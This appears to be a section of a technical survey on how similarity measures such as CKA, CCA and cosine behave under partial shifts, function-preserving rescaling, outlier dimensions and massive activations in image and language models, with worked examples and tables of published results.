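The best-supported explanation concerns output embeddings, the vectors (one per vocabulary token) that a language model multiplies with its final activations to score each possible next token. At each training step, the gradient pushes the correct token's vector towards the final activations and all the others away from them. Under plain gradient descent these updates add up to zero, so the mean vector stays where it started. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that under Adam, the standard optimiser, they no longer do. Adam divides each vector's update by the recent size of its gradients, which magnifies the updates of rare tokens, and the embeddings as a whole drift away from zero.

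The modified optimiser uses one scale for all tokens. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this reduced the length of the mean embedding from 0.82 to 0.03 times the average length of the embeddings. The correlation between the cosine similarities of embeddings and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57.

This is good evidence about embeddings, but similarity measures usually compare the activations of hidden layers, where the cause is less clear. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports anisotropy in image and audio models and in untrained layers, and links it to sharp attention patterns, in which a token draws on only a few others. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the large models of the Pythia family have isotropic embedding spaces, so anisotropy isn't inevitable.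 *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) traces anisotropy to token frequency and to the directions that training amplifies. It also reviews evidence that concentrating activations in a few directions may help a model generalise.

Whether a measure should ignore the offset depends on whether the offset affects the model's output. For output embeddings it does not, because subtracting the mean embedding changes every token's score by the same amount and so leaves the probabilities unchanged (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*). In the middle of a network it may, because the next layer's output may depend on the offset. CKA is 1 in both cases if two sets of activations differ only by an offset, so a perfect score does not show that two models will behave alike.

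### What centring leaves behind

Centring can also make cosine less accurate. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a language model's representations of 169 demographic groups with survey data on the same groups. Centring raised the correlation over all pairs of groups from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The study kept the raw cosines because its analysis depends on comparisons within a type.

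Some researchers also remove the largest principal components. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) argues that this discards information and that the right number of components differs between models. It proposes whitening instead, but whitening, like CCA, amplifies directions that may be mostly noise. Hämmerl and colleagues found that whitening and similar corrections improved cross-language sentence matching for the original models but did little or nothing for the sentence-embedding model, which was already much more isotropic.

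CKA subtracts the mean activation over all inputs, so adding the same offset to every input's activations does not change the score. This subtraction cannot remove an offset that only some inputs share, so such an offset can change the score.

### The limit of CKA when some inputs move

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derive what such a partial shift does to linear CKA. Take a centred representation X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a subset S of the inputs where it is and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

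ρ / (1 − ρ) × |mean of S|² / (mean of |x|²) × √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs in S, |mean of S| is the length of the average activation vector of those inputs, the mean of |x|² is taken over all inputs and equals the total variance of X, and D is the effective dimension of X. All of these describe X before the shift. The direction of the shift does not appear in the formula.

The first factor is 1 if half the inputs move and close to 0 if nearly all of them do. The second measures how far the average of the unmoved inputs already lay from the overall centre. Their product is the share of X's variance that lies between the moved and unmoved groups. After a very large shift, the only direction that matters in the copy is the one separating these groups, so CKA depends on how prominent that split already was in X. The factor √D comes from CKA's normalisation. If X has D equally strong directions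 and the split coincides with one of them, the share is 1/D and the limit is 1/√D.

Davari and colleagues expect the limit to be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. That reason is weak, because shrinking all activations reduces the numerator and denominator of the second factor equally. A better reason is that most ways of dividing the inputs into two groups account for very little of the variance.

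The four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are the rows of the layer [u, v] from the previous section, and they provide a check.

| Inputs moved by 10 | Linear CKA | Limit of CKA for large shifts | Mean CCA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First two, along a new third axis | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.83 |
| First and last, along a new third axis | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

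In the last row, the new column is (10, 0, 0, 10), which centring turns into (5, −5, −5, 5), or 5w. The copy therefore has variances of 1, 1 and 25, and CKA is 2 / (√2 × √627), or about 0.06. The unmoved points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) average to zero, so the limit is 0. In the second row, the unmoved points average to (−1, 0), and the formula gives 1 × 1/2 × √2, or 0.71.

The low score in the last row reflects a real difference. No linear readout of the original two coordinates can separate the first and last inputs from the other two, but the new coordinate does so by itself. The copy still contains both original coordinates, so any readout fitted to the original works unchanged on the copy if it ignores the third coordinate, and CCA stays at 1.

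### Outliers and linear classifiers

The theorem also covers a single outlier. If S is one input, moving all the others away from it is equivalent to moving that input the opposite way, because CKA ignores the common shift. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 20 and an outlier that started at an average distance from the centre, CKA approaches about 0.0004 as the outlier moves further away. One input can therefore bring CKA almost to zero, but it has to move a long way. Along a new axis, halving the score takes a shift of about 62 times the typical length of an activation vector. If half the inputs move together and the two halves had the same mean, a shift of 1.2 times that length is enough.

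Another corollary is that CKA can fall even when the same linear classifier works equally well before and after the shift. Suppose a flat boundary separates S from the other inputs. Moving the others parallel to that boundary keeps every input on its own side and at the same distance from it, but the limit of CKA is as low as for any other direction. Similarly, a partial shift doesn't affect a network's next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the shift.

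Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on two 1,000-dimensional cubes of side 1, each containing 10,000 random points, with centres 1.1 apart. They moved one cube away from the other in a random direction, without changing the arrangement of points within either. Linear CKA soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. A shift of 5 roughly halves the score, although two points in the same cube are typically 13 apart.

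They also used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They took the activations of its last hidden layer for 10,000 images and moved those of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped towards 0, while the same linear classifier still classified both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image had a similar effect, but only at much larger distances, as the theorem implies.

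### Networks retrained to produce chosen scores

After these tests, in which they edited the activations by hand, Davari and colleagues asked whether a working network could produce misleading scores without such edits. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network to reproduce its original outputs while matching a CKA map of their choice. A CKA map is a table of the CKA between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers often use such maps to compare architectures.

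The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Versions in which all layers looked alike or all looked different reached 85.5% and 85.4%, respectively. Other versions, with similarity maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, reached 85.3 to 85.7%. On corrupted images, the original network had an accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 66.0% for the version whose layers all looked alike and 65.5% for the one whose layers all looked different. A small vision transformer was harder to manipulate in one direction, losing 3.5 percentage points of accuracy when all its layers were made to look different.

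Although the training did not specify how these networks should change their CKA scores, the version with uniformly high CKA shows the kind of partial shift that the theorem describes. In a plot of its last hidden layer, a group of images from one class lies far from everything else.

These results show that accuracy constrains a CKA map very little. They don't show that ordinary training produces arbitrary maps, since the team optimised the networks directly to produce them. But high CKA scores can mislead even without such optimisation. In the same study, the early layers of a trained network had high CKA with those of both an untrained network and one trained on random labels, although the three networks' filters looked quite different and were not equally useful for classification.

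### The block structure of large image networks

Partial shifts also arise in ordinary training, and they led to a puzzling finding that Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith reported in 2021. In CKA maps of very wide or deep image classifiers, large blocks of consecutive layers looked nearly identical, which suggested that many of the layers were redundant. But when they trained the same architecture again from a different random start, the block reappeared with layers that looked very different from those of the first network.

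*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced both observations to a small number of images. Inside a block, the first principal component holds most of the variance, so CKA mainly measures whether two layers share that component. A few images have values along it that are orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random initialization. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white images had much less effect.

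Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images and recomputing the map made the block disappear in all three 164-layer networks examined. In one of them, removing 1% was enough. The dominant images have unusually large activations that point in similar directions, so they amount to a subset shifted far from the rest.

High CKA within a block therefore shows that its layers pass along the same strong response to a few images, but gives little information about how they treat the other 90% or more. Low CKA between networks partly reflects which images became dominant in each. Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty that stopped the first component from taking up too much of the variance. The blocks vanished, accuracy did not suffer, and networks from different random starts looked more alike. Because the penalty changes what the networks learn, this result doesn't establish how similar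 the original networks were apart from their dominant images.

### How common are partial shifts?

Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that many applications may never encounter some of the changes they studied. The block structure suggests that this view is too reassuring for large networks trained on small datasets, the setting Nguyen and colleagues studied. It is still an open question whether language models trained on much larger and more varied data behave the same way. The retrained networks are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because developers have no reason to optimise a CKA map. Davari and colleagues are most concerned about cases where the training procedure is unknown or inconsistent, such as downloaded pretrained models. This is often true of comparisons between publicly released models.

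### Do RBF kernels help?

RBF CKA limits the influence of a single outlier. Its kernel values lie between 0 and 1, so moving one input far away can change only that input's row and column of the Gram matrix, and each entry by at most 1. Among thousands of inputs, this hardly affects the score. The protection depends on the bandwidth σ. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) shows that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as σ grows, and that the two start to agree when σ is roughly the ratio of the largest distance between inputs to the median distance. Distant outliers, which make linear CKA least reliable, raise this ratio, so a σ near the median distance keeps the RBF score well away from the linear one.

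When a large group moves together, RBF CKA does little better. In the test with two cubes, it also fell below 0.2. With σ at 0.2 times the median distance, it didn't change at all, but probably only because the Gram matrix then records little more than that each input is identical to itself, which is true of any representation. At that bandwidth, two inputs at the median distance have a kernel value of about 0.000004, and in 1,000 dimensions almost all distances are close to the median. Davari and colleagues also note that such small bandwidths are much less informative. They also manipulated RBF CKA maps with σ at 0.8 times the median, at accuracies of 84.3 to 85.5%.

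Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. Nguyen and colleagues found the same for small networks, but in large ones the kernels gave different maps, and the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks. When they removed the dominant images, the blocks disappeared under every kernel they tried, and so did most of the disagreement between kernels. Recomputing a score without the inputs with the largest activations is therefore a more direct check than switching kernels.

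## Rescaling and changes of basis that leave the output unchanged

A function-preserving change alters a network's weights and activations but leaves its outputs identical. If a similarity score is sensitive to such changes, two networks that compute the same function can look different. For example, stretching some directions of a representation relative to others lowers CKA, even though later weights can often compensate exactly. Partial shifts also lower CKA, by adding structure that the representation did not have before. Which changes later weights can undo depends on where in the network the activations come from.

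### What later weights can undo

Reordering a layer's neurons is the simplest change of basis that leaves the output unchanged. A permutation matrix P turns the layer's activations h into Ph and the next layer's weight matrix W into WP⁻¹, so their product is still Wh. Of the measures compared so far, reordering affects only those that match coordinates one to one, such as paired cosine.

Single neurons can be rescaled in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number τ multiplies its activation by τ, and dividing its outgoing weights by τ cancels the effect. Each neuron can have its own τ. Smoother activation functions do not allow this, but many language models have gated layers, which multiply the output of a smooth function by a second, purely linear signal that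 the weights can rescale freely.

A linear output layer allows the most freedom. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) describe replacing the pair (h, W) with (Vh, WV⁻¹), where V is any invertible matrix. The output stays the same because WV⁻¹Vh = Wh. The only condition is that the earlier layers can produce Vh, which they can if h itself comes from a linear map.

In the four-input example from earlier, the layer [10u, v] with output weights (0.1, 1) and the layer [u, 10v] with output weights (1, 0.1) both output u + v. Mean CCA between the two layers is 1, but linear CKA is 0.02 and Procrustes similarity is 0.20. With k = 1, the neighbour overlap is 0 because each input's nearest neighbour has the same sign of u in the first layer and the same sign of v in the second.

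Attention heads also allow changes of basis that leave the output unchanged. A head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and uses only their inner product. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every inner product the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that angles and lengths measured on queries or keys are properties of a particular choice of weights, not of the model. Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent token positions, allows fewer such changes, but they still include stretching some directions more than others.

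The same change has no effect on a transformer's residual stream, its running vector of activations. But in many current language models, no fixed adjustment of the weights can compensate for stretching one direction of the residual stream itself. These models divide the vector by its length before passing it to a layer, and the stretch changes that length by a different factor for each input. Rotation and isotropic scaling don't cause this problem.

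| Source of the activations | Changes that the weights can undo | Measures that ignore all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ReLU layer | reordering, positive rescaling of each neuron | CCA |
| Queries or keys of an attention head | any invertible linear map (fewer with rotary encoding) | CCA |
| Last layer before a linear output | any invertible linear map that earlier layers can produce | CCA |
| Residual stream with length normalisation | orthogonal transformation, isotropic scaling | CCA, CKA, Procrustes similarity |

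CKA is often criticized for counting changes as differences even when they leave the output unchanged. This criticism therefore applies much more to the first three rows than to the residual stream, where researchers make most comparisons of language models.

### Rescaled copies of three image classifiers

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, measured how far the scores move in three pretrained image classifiers. Armenta multiplied each neuron by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the other weights so that the outputs stayed the same, then compared the last hidden layer of each original network with that of its rescaled copy on 25,000 images. This was repeated with 50 random draws per network, and the table gives the average scores.

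| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (debiased) | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| RSA | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.958 |
| Distance correlation | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.970 |
| Procrustes distance, as a share of its maximum | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Armenta reports that all eight measures that returned a value register the change. Six of them are distinct measures of the activations, and all six changed. The other two are CKA restated as an angle and a comparison of the outputs, whose value stayed at about 0.001 or below, as it should when the outputs are unchanged.

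The two Procrustes rows describe the same change, as a distance of 0.30 of the maximum and as a similarity of 0.92. The distance grows with the square root of the lost similarity, so small losses look larger on the distance scale.

Armenta tested CCA on synthetic activations, not on the three networks. Mean CCA stayed at 1 even with 30 inactive neurons or a scaling factor as small as 0.00003. SVCCA gave 0.97 to 0.99, because rescaling changes which principal components it keeps. PWCCA also stays at 1, because it is a weighted mean of correlations that all equal 1. This holds only when a network is compared with its own rescaled copy. If it is compared with a different network, rescaling can change the weights and therefore the PWCCA score.

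These changes are small compared with real differences between networks. Debiased CKA between two of the three architectures was 0.36 to 0.54, and between a trained network and an untrained one it was at most 0.06. Scores near 0.9 are probably typical of random factors in this range, because each entry of the Gram matrix sums over more than a thousand neurons and the factors largely average out. CKA can fall lower with other factors. If a single neuron is multiplied by a very large factor, the Gram matrix depends almost entirely on that neuron, and CKA falls to the score between the whole layer and that neuron alone.

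Armenta instead compares what the networks compute near each input. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around almost every input, and the proposed "knowledge matrix" lists how much each pixel contributes to each class score there, with one more column for the biases. Changes that preserve the network's function do not affect the matrix, and it has the same shape for every architecture. But claims about converging representations concern how the hidden layers are organised, and the matrix contains no information about that. In Armenta's test of detecting manipulated images, ordinary last-layer activations also did better than the matrix with five of six detectors.

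### When equal predictions force equal representations

So far this section has covered what can change while the outputs stay the same. Identifiability theory addresses the reverse problem of how much the representations of two separately trained networks can still differ if the networks give the same outputs.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) addresses this question for the last layer of a broad class of models that includes language models such as GPT-2. These models assign each possible output y a vector g(y) and take its inner product with the last-layer activations f(x). The softmax function then turns these inner products into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose two such models, with last-layer activations f and f′, agree on every probability. The argument has three steps.

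1. Take the ratio of the probabilities of two outputs, a and b. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x). Since the models agree on the probabilities, this equals (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x).
2. If the layer has M dimensions, collect M such pairs of outputs. Put the differences g(a) − g(b) into the columns of a matrix L, and those of the other model into L′. The equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
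3. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) is a fixed invertible matrix times f(x), for every input x.

Step 3 requires at least M + 1 different outputs whose vectors point in sufficiently varied directions. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions easily has enough outputs. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 dimensions has too few, so two such classifiers can agree on every probability even though no linear map relates their last layers.

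Where the condition holds, the last layers of two models with equal predictions differ only by an invertible linear map. CCA ignores such maps, so it must be 1, while CKA can take a wide range of values. If a linear probe can read a concept from one model's last layer, a suitably transformed probe can also read it from the other's. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a later, related theorem in which, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

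Roeder and colleagues also compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. As they had expected, SVCCA similarity between the models was higher at the last layer than at three earlier ones. This supports the theorem only loosely, because the four models differ in width and in their predictions, and the theorem doesn't cover models that differ in either way.

Real models never agree exactly, and the theorem's conclusion can fail when they agree only approximately. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can have arbitrarily close predictions even though no linear map relates their last layers. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their construction starts with a model whose inputs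 form one cluster per label, each near its label's output vector. A second model assigns the same vectors to different labels and moves the clusters to match. Each input remains close to its own label's vector, but the clusters have different neighbours. Making the output vectors longer pushes the probability of the top label towards 1 in both models. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

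This is because step 1 of the proof uses ratios between all outputs, including very unlikely ones. Suppose two models are almost certain that an image shows a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of one in 100,000 and "ship" one in a billion, and the other swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0001, because it weights the disagreement on each output by that output's probability. But the ratio of "dog" to "ship" is 10,000 in one model and 1/10,000 in the other, and the last layers have to reflect that difference.

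Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in ordinary training, using two CIFAR-10 image classifiers with a two-dimensional last layer. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. Test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between the representations was 0.55. The example is weaker than the theorem because the classifiers' predictions were far from nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. It also fits ten classes into two dimensions, where each cluster has few possible neighbours.

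They also define a stricter distance between predictions, based on how much the log-probabilities differ, and prove that a small distance does limit how far the last layers can diverge. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of dimensions. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, it gives no useful bound unless the distance is below about 0.0001, and even the CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply. On small synthetic tasks, wider networks made closer predictions by this measure and had more similar last layers, so in practice the last layers of trained networks may be more similar than the theory guarantees. None of these results covers earlier layers, whose identifiability Nielsen and colleagues describe as an open problem.

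### How training selects a basis

When many bases give the same output, the basis a network learns must depend on something other than the output. Shi and colleagues analyze this for a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix W. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the data cannot determine V.

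Their Theorem 2 starts from a quantity that training preserves. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training in infinitely small steps, the difference EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value. At the best reconstruction, stretching a direction so that its squared length in E becomes ω makes its squared length in W equal to 1/ω. If the initial difference along that direction was λ, then ω − 1/ω = λ, so

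ω = (λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2

With λ = 0 there is no stretching, and with λ = 3 the squared length is 3.3. The random starting weights therefore determine how the final representation is stretched. Two runs from independent random starts have a CKA below 1 with probability 1, and more data doesn't change this.

Weight decay removes the ambiguity. Lengthening a direction in E means shortening it in W to keep the output unchanged, and the total penalty is lowest at one balance between the two, so all the best solutions have the same Gram matrix. Forcing W to be the transpose of E also removes the ambiguity. Starting with very small weights nearly removes it, because λ is then close to 0.

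Shi and colleagues tested this with 48 pairs of runs at each of several sample sizes. Without regularisation, none of the 48 pairs agreed on CKA, distances or neighbour sets at any size, nor did any of 500 pairs with unlimited data. With weight decay, transposed weights or small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 samples upwards. At those sizes, pairs from every training procedure, including the unregularised one, agreed reliably on the subspace that the representations span, which is the information that CCA uses. Agreement on CKA meant a score of at least 0.99, though, so a pair that failed could still look very similar by ordinary standards.

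The results matched the predictions less closely in nonlinear networks trained on CIFAR-5m, a much larger synthetic version of CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues passed the last hidden layer through nine linear coordinates before the output and compared those coordinates across runs. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on distances and neighbour sets, as predicted. But all 96 pairs also agreed on neighbour sets without weight decay, contrary to the team's prediction, and small starting weights helped less than expected. Momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next, was another source of imbalance. The theorem's mechanism does seem to operate in these networks, but it is only one of several influences.

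These results partly defend CKA. Random rescaling shows how a network's basis could change, but two networks trained by the same regularised recipe may settle on nearly the same basis up to rotation. The defence is weaker for models from different developers, who may use different amounts of weight decay. It is also uncertain for language models in general, because the theorem does not cover their usual optimiser, AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the training objective.

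### Arbitrary cosines

Cosine similarity has the same weakness in a simpler setting. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product. Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by 10 changes the cosines between items but leaves every prediction the same. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinate by 10 raises it to 0.98, and multiplying their second by 10 instead lowers it to −0.98.

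Whether training determines this scaling uniquely depends on the regularisation. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, which in these models is equivalent to dropout on the inputs, every rescaling is an equally good solution. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these solutions makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. If separate penalties apply to users and items, as with weight decay, the scaling and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues point out that unique cosines aren't necessarily meaningful, and leave open whether this scaling is the best for judging similarity.

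Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training for one geometry and measuring in another. If every item vector must have length 1 during training, then with enough varied items the coordinates can't be rescaled unequally. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because arbitrary rescaling has already changed their directions. This is a good defence for models trained on cosines, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions. It is harder to apply to the hidden layers of language models, which often normalise their activations but then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. The next weight matrix can compensate for any change to that factor.

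### An inner product taken from the output layer

Another solution is to keep the model as it is and choose an inner product that gives the same answer in every equivalent basis. In 2023, Park and colleagues proposed one for language models, called the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of basis that subtracts a constant vector from all output vectors, multiplies them by an invertible matrix A, and multiplies the last-layer activations by the inverse of A's transpose. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that the aim is to make concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently of each other, as male versus female and English versus French can.

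In practice, Park and colleagues choose A so that it whitens the output vectors. Replacing (h, W) with (Vh, WV⁻¹) then leaves the resulting cosines unchanged, because the whitening undoes V. Whitening also solves a problem with comparing probes and steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. If a steering vector and its matching probe are both (1, 1), stretching the first coordinate by 10 turns the steering vector into (10, 1) and the probe into (0.1, 1), since the probe has to give the same readings as before. Their ordinary cosine drops from 1 to 0.20, although both still do the same thing. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works in every basis unless one first chooses an inner product.

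When the output vectors are whitened, the inner product between the last-layer activations for two inputs equals the covariance, across the vocabulary, of the scores that the model gives each token for those inputs. CKA based on this inner product would therefore compare the two models' outputs. It would no longer depend on an arbitrary basis, but it would reveal little about the models' internal organisation beyond what their outputs already show. The method also has no obvious equivalent for earlier layers, which have no single output matrix to define the inner product.

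### Does a harmless change matter?

Both CKA and CCA therefore seem to have a drawback. CKA counts some changes as differences even though they leave the network's output the same. CCA ignores those changes, but it also ignores the differences in scale that Kornblith and colleagues want a measure to detect.

A function-preserving change leaves a network's current outputs alone, but it can alter how the network responds to further training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes only the output weights, with one step of plain gradient descent on input x. The output for another input x′ then changes in proportion to the inner product of h(x) and h(x′). In the layer [u, v], this inner product is 0 for the first two inputs, so training on one leaves the other's output unchanged. In [10u, v] it is 99, so the same step changes both outputs, even though the two networks gave identical outputs before it.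 This inner product is an entry of the Gram matrix (before centring), so CKA is sensitive here to a real difference in how the networks respond to training.

Similarly, a network that has shrunk a direction is more likely to lose the information in it to noise. If rounding or some other disturbance adds errors of size 1 to every activation in [10u, v], the errors are as large as the signal in v but only a tenth of the signal in 10u.

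Another reply is to test function directly through model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a trained connecting map and checks whether the combination still works. A linear connecting map can absorb any V, so rescaling that leaves the output unchanged can't lower the score. Almudévar and Ortega show that a fair test has to run in both directions. Within one network, an early layer always connects successfully to later layers, but the reverse can fail because the later layers may have discarded information. They also prove that representations with the same information about the input support the same tasks, but representations that support the same task may differ in everything the task doesn't need. Successful stitching on one task is therefore weak evidence of a shared representation.

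Yao and colleagues want researchers to state, as part of any claim, which changes they regard as leaving the representation the same. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma less severe. CCA is the better measure for reusing a probe that can be refitted without a penalty on large weights, because stretching is then irrelevant. Stretching does matter when predicting how two models will respond to the same fine-tuning, so CKA is more relevant there. Reporting both is informative when there are far more inputs than dimensions. High CCA with low CKA indicates that the two layers contain much the same information at different scales, and whether that counts as convergence depends on the claim. If CCA is low as well, rescaling alone cannot explain the difference, although noise in low-variance directions still might.

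## Dimensions that dominate the score

Training alone often makes a few of a network's directions much larger than the rest. In many language models, a handful of coordinates then largely determine the similarity score. Their influence depends on how strongly the measure weights a direction by its variance.

### How variance becomes weight

One way to find a direction's weight is to destroy it and see how far the score falls. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, replaced the activity along one principal component with random noise of the same variance and compared the altered data with the original. If λₖ is the variance of the replaced component, the scores fall to about

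CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Procrustes similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Recordings from five experiments on monkeys matched both formulas. Mean CCA behaves differently because whitening gives every direction the same variance. If there are *p* dimensions and many more inputs, replacing any one component with noise lowers mean CCA by about 1/*p*.

Squaring makes a large difference in wide layers. Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, and all but one have the same standard deviation. The remaining coordinate accounts for half of the CKA score once its standard deviation is 8 times that of the others, but for half of the Procrustes similarity only once it is 64 times as large. Its share of mean CCA is always 1/4,096. Real coordinates are correlated, which makes it harder for one coordinate to dominate CKA. If the other coordinates have an effective dimension of 20, the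 standard deviation needed to account for half of the CKA score rises from 8 to about 30 times that of the others.

All three measures centre the activations, so a large but constant coordinate does not affect them, although it can dominate raw cosine similarity.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

A coordinate can be large on most inputs or only on a few tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, use the term "outlier dimension" only for the first kind. They rank the absolute values of all activations in a layer and call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median activation falls in the top 1%. By this definition, the last layer of each of eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions in total.

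Massive activations are extreme values on specific tokens, often the first token of a text or a punctuation mark. Macocco and colleagues describe them as about 1,000 times the mean, with typically four or fewer per model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they occur only in intermediate layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block. The block's output contains the massive activations once that channel's value passes a threshold.

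A few such tokens are enough to dominate a score. Suppose a coordinate reaches 8,000 on one token in 512 and stays near 0 on the others. Its standard deviation is then about 353. If the other coordinates of a 4,096-dimensional layer have standard deviations of 1, this coordinate accounts for 97% of the variance. Two models that both have such an activation on the first token would have a CKA close to 1, however differently they represented the other 511 tokens. Within one model, if the massive activations keep their direction from layer to layer, a CKA map may show a block of near-identical layers, much as a few dominant images produced blocks in large image classifiers. Comparing only the last token of each prompt avoids most of this problem.

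The value of 8,000 comes from *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which recorded activations at selected words in 25 language models. The largest absolute values in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B were around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, very few principal components were enough to explain 90 or 95% of the variance in the middle layers. The number of components needed declined gradually in BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2.

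Part of this contrast may come from whether a model puts a special marker in front of every text. Llama, Gemma and BERT do, so no selected word can be the first token. Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia don't by default, so a word at the start of a sentence can itself carry the massive activation. The choice of tokens could therefore make two models look more different than they are.

Despite the collapse in variance, linear probes could still read an English word's grammatical form, such as singular or plural, with about 90% accuracy or more at almost every depth. A CKA score computed in the middle layers would mostly reflect one or two directions, while the information the probes used might lie in others.

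### Cosine similarity in GPT-2 and BERT

Researchers first noticed the problem in cosine similarity. The cosine between two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) averages these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, for four models with 768 dimensions each. The table shows one highly anisotropic layer per model. Its last column gives the share of the variation in cosine that remains predictable from the other 765 dimensions.

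| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the three largest | Variation explained without those three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |

The last column matters most for anyone using cosine to compare inputs, because it shows that removing these dimensions changes the ranking of pairs almost completely. The ranking changes because the dimensions vary a great deal as well as being large. A large but constant dimension would raise every cosine without changing which pairs look most alike. Much of what these dimensions track is trivial, since in all four models they responded strongly to full stops, to the first position in the text, or to both.

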